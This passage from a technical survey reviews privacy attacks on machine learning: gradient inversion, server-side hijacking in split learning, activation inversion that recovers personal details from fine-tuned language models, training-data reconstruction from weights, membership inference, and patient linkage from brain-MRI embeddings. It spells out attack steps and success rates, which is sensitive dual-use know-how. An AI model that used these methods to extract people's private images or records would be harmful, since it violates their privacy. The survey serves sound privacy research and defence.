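An untrained network's gradients differ more from picture to picture than a trained network's do. Usynin and colleagues add that gradients are larger at the start of training, which makes it the best time to attack. Pictures with the same label also have similar gradients. When Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 pictures, their reconstructions were more accurate when all the labels differed (a PSNR of 22.0 decibels) than when all four were the same (14.0 decibels).

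Normalisation can help or hinder the attacker. Batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks use, shifts and rescales activations using their mean and variance. In training mode, it calculates these from the current batch, so each activation affects how the others are normalised. When the trained network is used, it applies fixed averages from earlier batches instead. Valadi and colleagues could not recover recognisable pictures from a standard ResNet-18 in training mode, but could when the client computed its gradients with fixed averages. They also recovered recognisable pictures in training mode from a ResNet-18 of the same depth and width that applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution instead of after it.

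Batch normalisation creates another leak. Clients often send the server their running averages, which software by default updates as nine-tenths of the old value plus one-tenth of the batch's value. The server already has the old value because it sent it. If it sent a mean of 2.0 and got back 2.3, the batch's mean was 10 × 2.3 − 9 × 2.0 = 5. The attacker can recover the mean and variance this way for every channel of every normalisation layer and require the guessed images to match them. Averages of activations can therefore help reconstruct a batch even when nobody has saved the individual activations.

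### Results under realistic conditions

Federated clients usually train for several steps before sending an update, a procedure called FedAvg, so the server receives only the total change and not the gradient of any one batch. Guo and colleagues tested this on 32 × 32 pixel images. Even when the attacker knew the client's training settings and could imitate its steps, the reconstructions had a PSNR of only 11.5 to 15.2 decibels. A single saved gradient is therefore more dangerous than an update that covers several steps.

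Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker more favourable conditions, with one image per batch, one training step and a known label. They attacked five modern networks trained on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels. The attack recovered part of an image, with rough shapes and colours, only from Swin-T, a vision transformer that compares patches within small windows. It produced only traces of colour for ConvNeXt-T and SwinV2-T, and almost pure noise for MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16. With a second image in the batch, the result for Swin-T was also almost pure noise.

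They then started the search from the real picture with some noise added, using versions of the networks adapted to CIFAR-10. For ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the quality of the result depended on the starting point. The gradients added little, and much of the improvement over the noisy start probably came from the smoothing penalty. The two Swin networks gave accurate reconstructions from any start, although reconstruction had been difficult with the normal ImageNet version of SwinV2-T.

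The study is limited in important ways because it used one target picture per setting, excluded attacks with learned image priors, and judged success partly by eye. Valadi and colleagues also warn that their conclusions don't cover common medical-imaging set-ups. These often use small convolutional networks and low-resolution pictures, which resemble the configurations they found vulnerable.

Learned priors can make gradient inversion look stronger than it is. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that searches among the pictures a GAN can produce. When they replaced the real gradient with random noise and gave the attacker the correct label, the attack still produced plausible pictures of the right kind of object, which came from the label and the generator. Usynin and colleagues used a different prior, steering the search towards the activations of the attacker's own pictures of the same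 class. This improved the reconstructions, but some of the added detail may have come from the attacker's pictures.

The near-perfect results of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi don't contradict these failures, because they concern a different kind of first layer. But they do weaken the reason Guo and colleagues and Valadi and colleagues give for largely setting aside exact recovery, which is that it requires a server that tampers with the network. If the network already starts with a fully connected ReLU layer, a saved gradient is enough without any tampering.

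### Attacks that change the network

An active attacker can add such a layer. In the Robbing the Fed attack, the server inserts a layer whose units all measure the same property of a picture, such as its brightness, but switch on at different levels. Two neighbouring units respond to the same pictures except those whose brightness falls between their levels. If there is only one such picture, subtracting one unit's gradients from the other's isolates that picture's contribution, and the usual division recovers the picture. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 units and recovered 61 of 64 ImageNet photographs from a single batch.

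Clients can check the weights for tampering by a malicious server before local training begins. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes a statistical check for this, and argues that with such checks malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical federated learning. These checks don't protect against a passive attacker, who doesn't alter the weights.

The line between passive and active attacks isn't always clear. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attack vision transformers that clients adapt with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights. This produces far fewer gradients and none for the position embeddings, the numbers that mark where each patch belongs, so reconstructions often have patches in the wrong places. Their server therefore has clients train extra position embeddings in each layer. On single CIFAR-10 pictures,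 this raised the PSNR of an existing attack by 10.1 decibels.

The server in Badiya and colleagues' work chooses the design, and a trace from an ordinary LoRA run would not contain the extra gradients. They call the server honest-but-curious because it announces the design and follows the protocol. Guo and colleagues attacked ordinary LoRA training and recovered small pictures fairly well, but failed on ImageNet photographs at higher resolution.

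### Hijacking the activations in split learning

In split learning, the server receives activations for every training image without having to work back from gradients. What it lacks is the client's early layers, which it would need for a white-box search. In 2021 Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi published a way round this, the feature-space hijacking attack. Gawron and Stubbings (2022), in *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, describe how it works:

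1. The server trains its own encoder and decoder on public pictures similar to the private ones.
2. It trains another network, a discriminator, to tell the client's activations from those of its own encoder.
3. It should send the client gradients that improve the shared task. Instead, it sends gradients that make the client's activations harder for the discriminator to tell apart.
4. Once the client's layers encode pictures in the same way as the server's encoder, the server's decoder can turn the client's activations into pictures.

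The client believes that it is taking part in normal training.

Gawron and Stubbings tested whether differential privacy stops the attack, using handwritten digits from MNIST as the private images. The client limited the size of each gradient and added random noise before updating its layers. A smaller value of the privacy parameter, ε, means more noise and stronger protection.

| ε | Training steps | Reconstructions |
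|---|---|---|
| No noise | 10,000 | Successful |
| 100 | 10,000 | Much more accurate than with ε = 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | Poor, but still improving |
| 10 | 100,000 | Very accurate |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | Much less accurate, but still improving |

The researchers conclude that the noise can at most delay the attack. At ε = 0.5 this is a prediction, because the run ended before the reconstructions became accurate. A client that stopped training at that point would have kept much of the detail in its images private.

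They explain that the client added noise to its weight updates but not to the activations it sent. Noise in the updates limits what the weights can memorise about any one picture, but each activation still depended directly on a private picture. A privacy guarantee about a network's weights therefore doesn't extend to activations that the network computes from private images.

The attack also depends on what the public pictures show. When Gawron and Stubbings used photographs of clothing and left all bags out of the public set, the decoder reconstructed some private images of bags as shoes.

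Anyone with the server's decoder could still read activations saved from a hijacked run. In honest split learning, the activations aren't shaped to suit a decoder, so a later reader would need the client's weights, query access or example pairs of images and activations, as with any other record. Because the weights change throughout training, weights or pairs from one step may not fit activations from another.

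### Passive reading in decentralised training

In *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025) found that weight changes during training may matter little when training starts from a public model. Their activation inversion attack concerns text. In their scenario, someone fine-tunes a public language model on private documents, using several computers that each hold a few layers. The operator of one computer does their share of the work correctly but saves the activations it receives.

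The attacker lacks both the private text and the current weights of the earlier layers but has the public model from which training began. They run public text through that model's early layers to get pairs of text and activations for training a decoder. This works because fine-tuning changes the activations only slightly. Dai and colleagues compared activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning and found a cosine similarity close to 1 in the early layers and above 0.5 in the later ones.

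The attack was tested on three models. Training was split into six stages, with the attacker at the third. The private text contained invented personal details, and the table shows how often the attack recovered a detail exactly, ignoring spaces and punctuation.

| Model | Email address | Phone number | Date of birth | Bitcoin address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 55% | 25% | 100% | 22% |
| Bloom-7B1 | 62% | 42% | 99% | 4% |
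| LLaMA3-8B | 42% | 16% | 95% | 3% |

Long random strings were the hardest to recover, although many of the failures had only a few wrong characters. For comparison, Dai and colleagues tried to extract the same details by prompting the fine-tuned models. Prompting never recovered more than 18% of the email addresses or 1% of the phone numbers, even though they had trained the models for five passes to encourage overfitting.

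The decoder had to have the same design as the model under attack. A decoder based on another model family still worked on the public text but failed almost completely on the private text from Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B. An attacker who knows which public model the training started from can easily meet this requirement.

A similar attack could work on images. If a hospital fine-tunes a public image encoder on patients' scans and releases activations from an early layer, an attacker could train a decoder on other images and their activations from the public version, without the hospital's weights. Text is easier to recover because the decoder only has to choose each word or word fragment from a fixed list, while a small shift in the activations could blur or distort a reconstructed image. The attack's success would depend on how much fine-tuning changes the image encoder's activations, and Dai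 and colleagues measured this change only for language models.

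## What weights reveal about training images, and whether activations can stand in for them

Developers publish a network's final weights far more often than a record of its training. These weights combine the effects of thousands of training steps, so an attacker can't recover an image from them with a single division, as is possible with one gradient. For some classifiers, though, the final weights satisfy an equation that links them to individual training images.

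### The equation behind the main attack

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, turned this equation into an attack. It applies to a network that sorts images into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Let Φ(x; θ) be the network's score for image x, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. If training continues long after the network has learned to label every training image correctly, the weights approach, up to an overall scale,

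θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(xᵢ; θ).

The sum runs over the training images. The gradient ∇Φ(xᵢ; θ) has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the score for image xᵢ changes as that weight increases. The multiplier λᵢ is never negative, and it is positive only for images on the margin, the ones the network classifies least confidently. All other images drop out of the equation, so the attack cannot find them.

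Suppose the network only computes a weighted sum of two pixels, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The gradient of the score is then the image itself. If the training images are (3, 1) with label 1 and (1, 3) with label −1, training settles on θ = (0.5, −0.5), which gives them scores of 1 and −1. The equation holds with both multipliers at 0.25:

0.25 · (3, 1) − 0.25 · (1, 3) = (0.5, −0.5).

An attacker who knows θ can look for images and multipliers that satisfy the equation. In this case they can't tell whether they have found the right ones, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit equally well and get the same scores. The two weights give only two equations for the four unknown pixel values in the two images.

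Larger networks supply many more equations. Haim and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 colour values each, such a network has about 4.1 million weights, while 500 training pictures have about 1.5 million values. The attack has four steps:

1. Start with random candidate images, at least twice as many as the training set is likely to contain, and a random multiplier for each.
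2. Compute the weighted sum of the candidates' gradients and compare it with θ.
3. Adjust the candidates and multipliers to shrink the squared difference, with penalties for negative multipliers and impossible pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 100,000 times.

Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings and used the real training images to pick out the best candidates. They attacked two classifiers, one trained on 500 pictures to separate animals from vehicles and the other on 500 handwritten digits to separate odd from even. They recovered dozens of training images from each, slightly noisy but easy to match to the originals. Ordinary model inversion on the same networks produced only blurred representatives of each class.

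These networks were unusually favourable to the attacker. Haim and colleagues trained them for a million passes through the data and started the first layer from very small weights, which improved the reconstructions. Recovery was harder with larger training sets and with convolutional networks. The theorem behind the equation also excludes networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so it does not cover ResNets or vision transformers.

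### How many weights the attacker needs

A network can fit every training label once it has more weights than training images. Recovering the images takes many more weights, according to Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*. They report that recovering the whole training set becomes possible when the number of trained weights (p) is well above the number of training images (n) times the number of values per image (d).

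They prove a version of this for random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the last layer learns. Let φ(x) be the first layer's activations for image x. Training from zero gives a last layer of the form

θ = a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ).

The trained weights are therefore a blend of the training images' activations. Publishing an activation record of the training set releases every activation vector separately, instead of the single blend released with the weights.

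Iurada and colleagues prove that if an attacker finds n candidate images whose activations can be combined to produce every φ(xᵢ), each candidate must be close to a real training image. Checking this condition directly requires knowing all the combinations of the training activations, which an activation record supplies but the weights don't. In experiments, however, the single blend in the weights was often enough. With 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of frogs and trucks, n × d is 307,200. The reconstruction error dropped when p reached roughly that size, and the search recovered all 100 pictures when p was ten times larger. The search also worked on two-layer networks and deep residual networks.

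By this rule, ResNet-50's roughly 25.6 million weights would be enough for about 170 photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. A network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs would need over 190 billion weights. The rule comes from much simpler models and concerns the whole training set, so it might still be possible to recover a few unusual images from a smaller network.

### Small classifiers trained on embeddings

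An attacker has far fewer numbers to recover when a team trains a small classifier on embeddings from a public encoder, with 768 per training example instead of 150,528 pixel values. In *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*, Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked such classifiers in two stages. They first used Haim and colleagues' equation to recover the embeddings from the classifier's weights, then inverted the embeddings to get pictures.

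Oz and colleagues used 100 photographs of food or of animals and plants in their main tests, and most of the classifiers labelled over 95% of new photographs correctly. They also varied the numbers of hidden units and training photographs. The table shows how many training embeddings had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.75) among the candidates.

| Hidden units | 10 photos | 100 photos | 300 photos | 500 photos | 2,000 photos |
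|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 90 | 108 | 79 | 23 |
| 500 | 10 | 73 | 31 | 13 | 3 |
| 50 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The widest classifier has about 1.54 million weights. With 2,000 photographs, the attacker must solve for almost exactly as many unknowns, because each photograph adds 768 numbers and a multiplier. The attack recovered only 1% of the embeddings in this case. It also did poorly on linear classifiers, which have far fewer weights because they have no hidden units.

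The attack doesn't depend on training the classifier for too long. In one test, the number of good matches levelled off after about 2,000 training steps, while accuracy on new photographs was still improving at 10,000.

The second stage, inverting embeddings into pictures, often limited how closely the results matched the original photographs. To separate the two sources of error, Oz and colleagues inverted the true embeddings as well as the recovered ones. Some pictures made from recovered embeddings looked more like the pictures made from the true embeddings than like the original photographs. ViT and DINO embeddings gave the best pictures, and DINOv2 embeddings were harder to invert. For CLIP, Oz and colleagues used an image generator, which kept the general content even when the match was poor. They gave the generator the length of each true embedding, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

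A published file of the same embeddings would let an attacker skip the first stage. They would have all 2,000 exact vectors instead of rough versions of 23, and adding embeddings of more photographs to the file wouldn't make any of the vectors harder to invert.

### False training sets that fit the same weights

As in the two-pixel example, many different training sets may satisfy the equation. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, tested how this affects an attack. They trained classifiers on one part of CIFAR-10 and started the search from pictures in another part. The search returned pictures similar to its starting ones, and training on them would have led to nearly the same weights. A refined version of Haim and colleagues' attack gave similar results, although it did recover one real training picture.

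Even from a random start, a reconstruction can look convincing and be wrong. Runkel and colleagues show five reconstructions, four of which closely match training images. The fifth looks just as realistic but doesn't closely match any training image. They conclude that the attacker's uncertainty preserves some privacy.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, explain where the false solutions come from. A ReLU unit that is switched on computes a plain weighted sum. In a two-layer network, an image's contribution to the equation therefore changes in proportion as the image changes, provided no unit switches on or off. An attacker's solution could replace (3, 1), with a multiplier of 0.25, by (4, 1) and (2, 1), with 0.125 each, because the total stays the same:

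0.125 · (4, 1) + 0.125 · (2, 1) = 0.25 · (3, 1).

Refael and colleagues prove that these false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones if the training images leave some direction unused. For example, if a corner pixel is 0 in every handwritten digit in the training set, a fully trained first layer ignores that pixel. A false set can then contain two copies of a digit, one with the corner at 1,000 and the other at −1,000. Each copy gets the same score as the original, and the contributions of their corner values to the equation cancel.

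Anyone attacking an image classifier knows which pixel values are possible, so they can reject any candidate training set that contains a value of −1,000. Refael and colleagues deliberately left this knowledge out of their proofs, whereas Haim and colleagues used it. The 500 pictures in Haim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test also left directions unused, since 500 pictures can't span 3,072 dimensions, but the attack still recovered dozens of the pictures. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much an attacker can be assumed to know.

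To weaken this knowledge, Refael and colleagues added a fixed amount to every pixel before training and gave the attacker no hint of it. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague traces of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed. They suggest a secret shift as a defence but acknowledge that an attacker might work it out from the model.

They also argue that longer training makes a network harder to attack, because false images can then lie further from the real ones. Haim et al. and Oz et al., however, found that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both can be true, because the proof is about which false solutions exist, while the experiments tested where a search with a sensible starting range ends.

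Oz and colleagues offer a partial way to recognise real solutions. Their repeated searches produced 25,000 candidate embeddings for one classifier, too many to invert at half an hour each. They sorted the candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the candidates in each of the 45 largest, and inverted only those averages. Many of the resulting pictures resembled training photographs, because independent searches tend to return to the same real embeddings. Agreement between searches is helpful evidence if they start from random numbers, but it would be less convincing if they all started from similar photographs, as in Runkel and colleagues' test.

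### Conditions under which recovery works

An attacker can also avoid the equation. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, attack classifiers made by adding new final layers to a pretrained network and training only those layers. Their attacker collects images similar to the private ones, draws many small training sets from them, and trains a separate "shadow" classifier on each. The attacker then uses the shadow classifiers' weights, paired with their training images, to train a reconstructor, a network that takes a classifier's weights and outputs one picture resembling a training image.

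The attacker needs to know the training recipe and the size of the private training set, but not the random starting weights. The attack also doesn't require the classifier to have been trained for an unusually long time.

Maciazek and Allison point out that a high success rate can be misleading, because an attacker who always submits the same typical 7 will often be close to some image in a large training set of handwritten digits by chance. They also compared each reconstruction with a fresh set of images the classifier had not trained on, and made the standard for a match strict enough that only 1% of reconstructions matched the fresh set. By that standard, the attack succeeded against 43% of digit classifiers, 22% of CIFAR-10 classifiers and 39% of face classifiers trained on 10 images each. With 40 training images, the rates fell to about 4% to 5%.

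These results are well above chance, so the weights did reveal something about particular training sets. The risk falls quickly as the training set grows, so the smallest sets are the most exposed. Protecting them also reduces accuracy the most. Training with enough differential privacy to stop the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points.

In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (May 2026), Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues proved a recovery guarantee for an attacker who knows the weights both before and after training. If a random-feature model has enough units, then with high probability any exact solution to the attacker's search contains, for every training image, an approximation closer to it than any two training images are to each other.

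This doesn't contradict Refael and colleagues, because the proof assumes an attacker who also knows the number of images and knows that every image, treated as a vector, has the same given Euclidean length. Splitting one image into two adds an image and gives at least one of the pair the wrong length. The proof also requires a smooth activation function with bounded output, which excludes ReLU, and it assumes that the search finds the best possible solution, whereas a real search may get stuck at a worse one.

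Tansley and colleagues recovered sets of 10 and 100 CIFAR-10 pictures from ReLU networks with up to five layers. They also found a way to reconstruct training data from narrower networks. When training doesn't use weight decay, a common adjustment that shrinks weights, every change to the first layer's weights is a combination of training images. The attacker can use the total change to work out which combinations are possible and search only among those. On artificial data, this roughly halved the width needed for reconstruction.

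All of these successes involved small training sets. Oz and colleagues used up to 2,000 images, and most of the other experiments used 500 or fewer. A hospital with a few dozen scans of a rare disease therefore has more reason to worry about releasing a classifier than a company with millions of photographs does.

Image generators can leak training images more directly. Iurada and colleagues note that earlier studies extracted training data from generative models with carefully chosen prompts. A generator's output is already a picture, so the attacker does not need to invert anything and may need only query access.

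### Activations on public images as a substitute for weights

Suppose a hospital trains an encoder on private scans, keeps the weights secret, and publishes activations for a public collection of images. If the choice of public images had nothing to do with the private training set D, the data processing inequality gives

I(D; H) ≤ I(D; θ),

where H is the published record. The record can't reveal more about the private scans than the weights would.

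Activations recorded on public images might still reveal the weights. For example, if a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and then applies ReLU, each positive activation gives one equation in the weights. If the public images (3, 1) and (1, 0) produce activations of 4 and 1, then 3w₁ + w₂ = 4 and w₁ = 1, so both weights are 1.

The same calculation could recover the first step of a private ViT-B/16 if the record included the tokens entering the first transformer layer. Each of a token's 768 entries depends on 768 weights and a constant that differs across the 196 patch positions, which makes 964 unknowns per entry. One photograph gives 196 equations for each entry, so five photographs would be enough in principle. In practice the attacker would need more, because many patches look alike and software rounds the activations.

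Later layers combine several operations, so the attacker would probably have to train a copy of each layer instead of solving for its weights. A record that covers only the final output helps much less. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025) recovers the weights of small networks in tests with handwritten digits, including networks with 100 times as many weights as available training images. The method adds a special kind of noise to enlarge the set of inputs, up to 35 times for those networks, and then trains a copy on the original network's outputs for them. An attacker with a fixed record can't obtain outputs for new inputs.

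Haim and colleagues' attack relies on an equation that holds for the weights produced by the private training run, so a copy that merely behaves like the original would not be enough. If the attacker trains a copy on public photographs and gets different weights, those weights mostly reflect the public photographs. Even with an exact copy, the attacker would face all the difficulties of recovering images from weights. Public activations can therefore stand in for the weights only if they cover enough layers and images, and even then they expose private images only if the real weights would.

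### Membership inference from hidden layers

Finding out whether a particular photograph was in the training set is easier than rebuilding it. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) examines attackers who can see inside a network. It reports that simply extending existing attacks to the activations of hidden layers was ineffective, and it presents stronger attacks that use gradients.

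Later attacks made more use of activations. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Cretu and colleagues that measures how much each internal activation contributes to the score for the correct label and uses shadow models to learn how training images differ from others. Another attack, LUMIA, trains a small classifier on the activations of each layer of a language or multimodal model and uses the highest membership score from these classifiers. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), which covers LUMIA, questions whether such simple classifiers are good enough.

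Taub and colleagues' white-box attack starts with random noise and briefly adjusts it to bring its activations closer to those of a candidate photograph. An existing membership test then checks whether the adjusted noise's gradient looks more like those of training images or of other images.

The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training image gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen outside image (0.5 for guessing). The adjustment raised the AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88 in tests that included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Matching deeper layers worked best. This shows that hidden layers carry information about membership, but the attacker needed the weights to adjust the noise and calculate its gradient, so an activation record alone would not have been enough.

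Some training images are much easier to identify than others. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out why for linear regression. They calculated how much higher the model's error on an example would be, on average, if the example had not been in the training set. For large training sets the difference is approximately

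2ε²h / (n − p),

where n is the number of training examples and p the number of values in each. The error ε is the distance between the example's label and the true underlying pattern, and the leverage h measures how unusual its values are. An example with twice the error and three times the leverage has a gap 12 times as large, which makes it easier to detect. The gap shrinks as the training set grows.

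For deep networks, Dorseuil and colleagues calculate a similar score from last-layer activations. It was better than the training error or the size of the gradient at finding the images most exposed to strong membership attacks. Someone with the training images' recorded last-layer activations, their labels and the model's predictions could probably rank the images similarly to see whose photographs are easiest to detect.

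All these methods depend on the activations of the photograph in question, which a record of other people's public photographs doesn't contain. Such a record could reveal membership if the publisher had secretly trained on some of the "public" photographs, because those photographs would have rows in it. An attacker who has the encoder and a record of its training set has the easier option of computing a candidate's activations and looking for a matching row.

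### What encoders memorise

Encoders that learn without labels also treat their training images differently. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, measured this with a variant of Feldman's memorisation score that doesn't need labels. They altered a photograph in two random ways, for example by cropping it, and measured the distance between the activations of the two versions. An encoder that has memorised the photograph places them closer together. If the average distance is a with the photograph in the training set and b without it, the memorisation score is

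(b − a) / (b + a).

Distances of 0.1 and 0.3 give a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means no memorisation, and 1 is the maximum. The table gives average scores for three of the eight convolutional layers in a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

| Layer | 100 random training images | 50 most memorised | 50 least memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.144 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.183 | 0.402 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.308 | 0.817 | 0.073 |

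Memorisation was generally greater in deeper layers and strongest for unusual images. Wang and colleagues also found individual units, including some in the first layers, that responded strongly to particular training images. Vision transformers showed a similar increase with depth, and their fully connected layers memorised more than their attention layers, which pass information between image patches.

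Wang and colleagues had to put the training image itself into the encoder to detect this memorisation. Déjà Vu, an earlier method by Meehan and colleagues, also starts with the training image. It compares the image's embedding with embeddings of labelled public pictures and counts the image as memorised if the nearest ones consistently share a label. The public embeddings don't contain the private training image.

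A unit that responds strongly to one person's training photograph might also respond to a public photograph of the same person. That response would leave a trace in the public record, but someone reading the record would need a way to connect the trace to the private photograph. Wang and colleagues measured memorisation and didn't try to recover images from it.

### Five kinds of release compared

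The table shows what attackers have achieved, but it doesn't rank the releases under equal conditions because the results come from different networks and image sizes. Some activation results use images from outside the encoder's training set, but this doesn't affect inversion.

| What someone releases | Whose images it exposes | What the attacker needs | Best demonstrated result |
|---|---|---|---|
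| Raw images | Everyone in the collection | Nothing else | The images themselves |
| Final weights | People in the training set, especially a small one | The network's design and some knowledge of the images; for classifiers on embeddings, also the public encoder | Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of 500 small pictures; Oz and colleagues recovered close matches for 90 of 100 embeddings |
| One training gradient | People in that batch | For exact recovery, a network that starts with a fully connected ReLU layer; otherwise, usually the matching weights and a very small batch | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi exactly recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 |
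| Activations on training images | Everyone with a row in the record | The encoder's weights, query access or example pairs | He and colleagues made near-perfect copies from an early layer; with one method, all of George and colleagues' reconstructions from ArcFace embeddings passed as the right person |
| Activations on public images | People in the public images; the private training set only through the weights | For private images, enough layers and examples to recover the weights, and then everything a weight attack needs | No published recovery of a private training image appears to exist |

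## Identifying people from a record without rebuilding the picture

Attempts to rebuild a picture from a single embedding often fail, as George and colleagues found with faces and general-purpose encoders. But an attacker can try to identify the person without rebuilding the picture, by comparing the embedding with those of pictures they already have. They can also train a classifier to estimate a fact about the person, such as their sex.

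Identifying a person takes far less information than reconstructing their picture. Picking out one person from 150 takes about 7 bits, and picking out one from 8 billion takes about 33. A 768-number embedding can hold hundreds of times that many bits, so an encoder could discard almost all the detail in a picture and still keep enough to identify the person.

Linkage means showing that two records belong to the same person, without necessarily learning who that person is. It becomes re-identification if one of the records includes a name. Attribute inference means estimating a fact about the person, which doesn't require matching two records.

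### Matching brain scans

A medical image can reveal which patient it came from. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, used a public collection of chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to train a network to recognise when two X-rays came from the same patient. When they searched for a patient's other X-rays, the closest match was correct 99.6% of the time. The network also recognised 86% of same-patient pairs taken twelve years apart.

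That network learned from X-rays labelled by patient, whereas hospitals usually compute the embeddings they share with encoders trained for other purposes. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, tested whether such encoders also make patients recognisable. In their scenario, a hospital runs a public encoder on its brain scans and releases one embedding per scan, without the scans or any names. The attacker has the embeddings, the encoder and other scans of some of the same patients, perhaps from another clinic. The attack doesn't involve any training:

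1. Run the encoder on every scan in the attacker's collection.
2. Compare a released embedding z with each resulting embedding z′, using the similarity score s = 1 / (1 + Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / (|zₖ| + |z′ₖ|)).
3. Rank the attacker's scans by this score and guess that the top one shows the same patient.

The score divides each difference by the combined size of the two entries being compared, so a few large entries can't outweigh many small ones. Suppose the released embedding is (100, 1) and two candidates in the attacker's collection have embeddings (90, 1) and (100, 3). The first candidate scores 1 / (1 + 10/190) = 0.95 and the second scores 1 / (1 + 2/4) = 0.67. The attacker picks the first, although the second is closer by ordinary distance.

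Bajar and colleagues tested five encoders, none of which had been trained to identify people. Three were trained on brain scans. AnatCL learned to place scans of people with similar anatomy and age close together, while 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL learned to recognise altered versions of the same scan. DINO-ViT learned from ordinary photographs, and SAM-Med3D learned to outline organs in medical scans.

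The test scans came from two datasets that none of the encoders had trained on, so the attack didn't depend on memorisation. OASIS-2 covers 150 people, with two to five scanning sessions each, at least a year apart. MIRIAD covers 69 people, with up to 12 scans each, taken over two weeks to two years. The researchers used each scan in turn as the released one and all the others as the attacker's collection. "Linkage" in the table is the share of scans for which the top match came from the same person.

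| Encoder | Linkage, OASIS-2 | Linkage, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Random guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

The paper's text gives a linkage rate of 89% for SAM-Med3D on MIRIAD, but its tables give 77.5%. SAM-Med3D's rate on OASIS-2 is only 13.9%, but that is still about 20 times the rate for guessing. The result for DINO-ViT is more surprising, because it had never trained on medical images. It also takes only 2D images, so Bajar and colleagues ran it on 30 slices of each brain and averaged the results into one vector. That vector still contained enough information about each person's anatomy to link most of the scans.

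AnatCL's high linkage rate probably comes from the anatomy it learned to represent. The three anatomical measurements used to guide its training worked nearly as well for linkage on their own as the full embeddings. The encoders also differ in design, training data and scan preparation, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

Bajar and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings labelled with each person's recorded sex and tested it on other people. The sex results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for women and the accuracy for men. The classifier was least accurate on embeddings from AnatCL, which had the highest linkage rates, and fairly accurate on those from SAM-Med3D, which had the lowest. A hospital that chose an encoder for its low linkage rate could therefore disclose more about its patients' sex.

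### How the number of candidates affects matching

Linkage was easier on MIRIAD partly because it has fewer people, more scans of each and shorter gaps between scans. When Bajar and colleagues kept only two to five scans per person, SAM-Med3D's rate fell from 77.5% to 59.1%, but AnatCL's fell only to 99.0%. Both collections are far smaller than a hospital's archive. In the test, the attacker also had another scan of every person. In practice, the attacker may not have one, and the top-ranked match will then be the wrong person.

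With more candidates, a stranger is more likely to look like the best match. If each stranger had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the correct scan, the attack would succeed 93% of the time with 69 people, 86% with 150 and almost never with 10,000. Real success rates don't follow this simple curve, because some people are much more distinctive than others.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, developed a way to forecast how the rate of correct identification falls in larger populations. They start from groups of people who share the same information and so can't be told apart. In a group of three, each person has a one-in-three chance of being matched correctly. As the population grows, more people fall into shared groups, at a rate that depends on how varied the information is and how many rare combinations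 it has. Their formula has one parameter for each of these two properties, and they estimate both from success rates measured in smaller populations.

For example, a method that identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 should identify about 21% among 10,000. Rocher and colleagues checked the formula on 476 sets of measurements, including some for face recognition. Forecasts for populations ten times larger had a typical error of 5.1 percentage points. The brain MRI results are too few for such a forecast, since each collection gives only one population size and the two collections differ in other ways.

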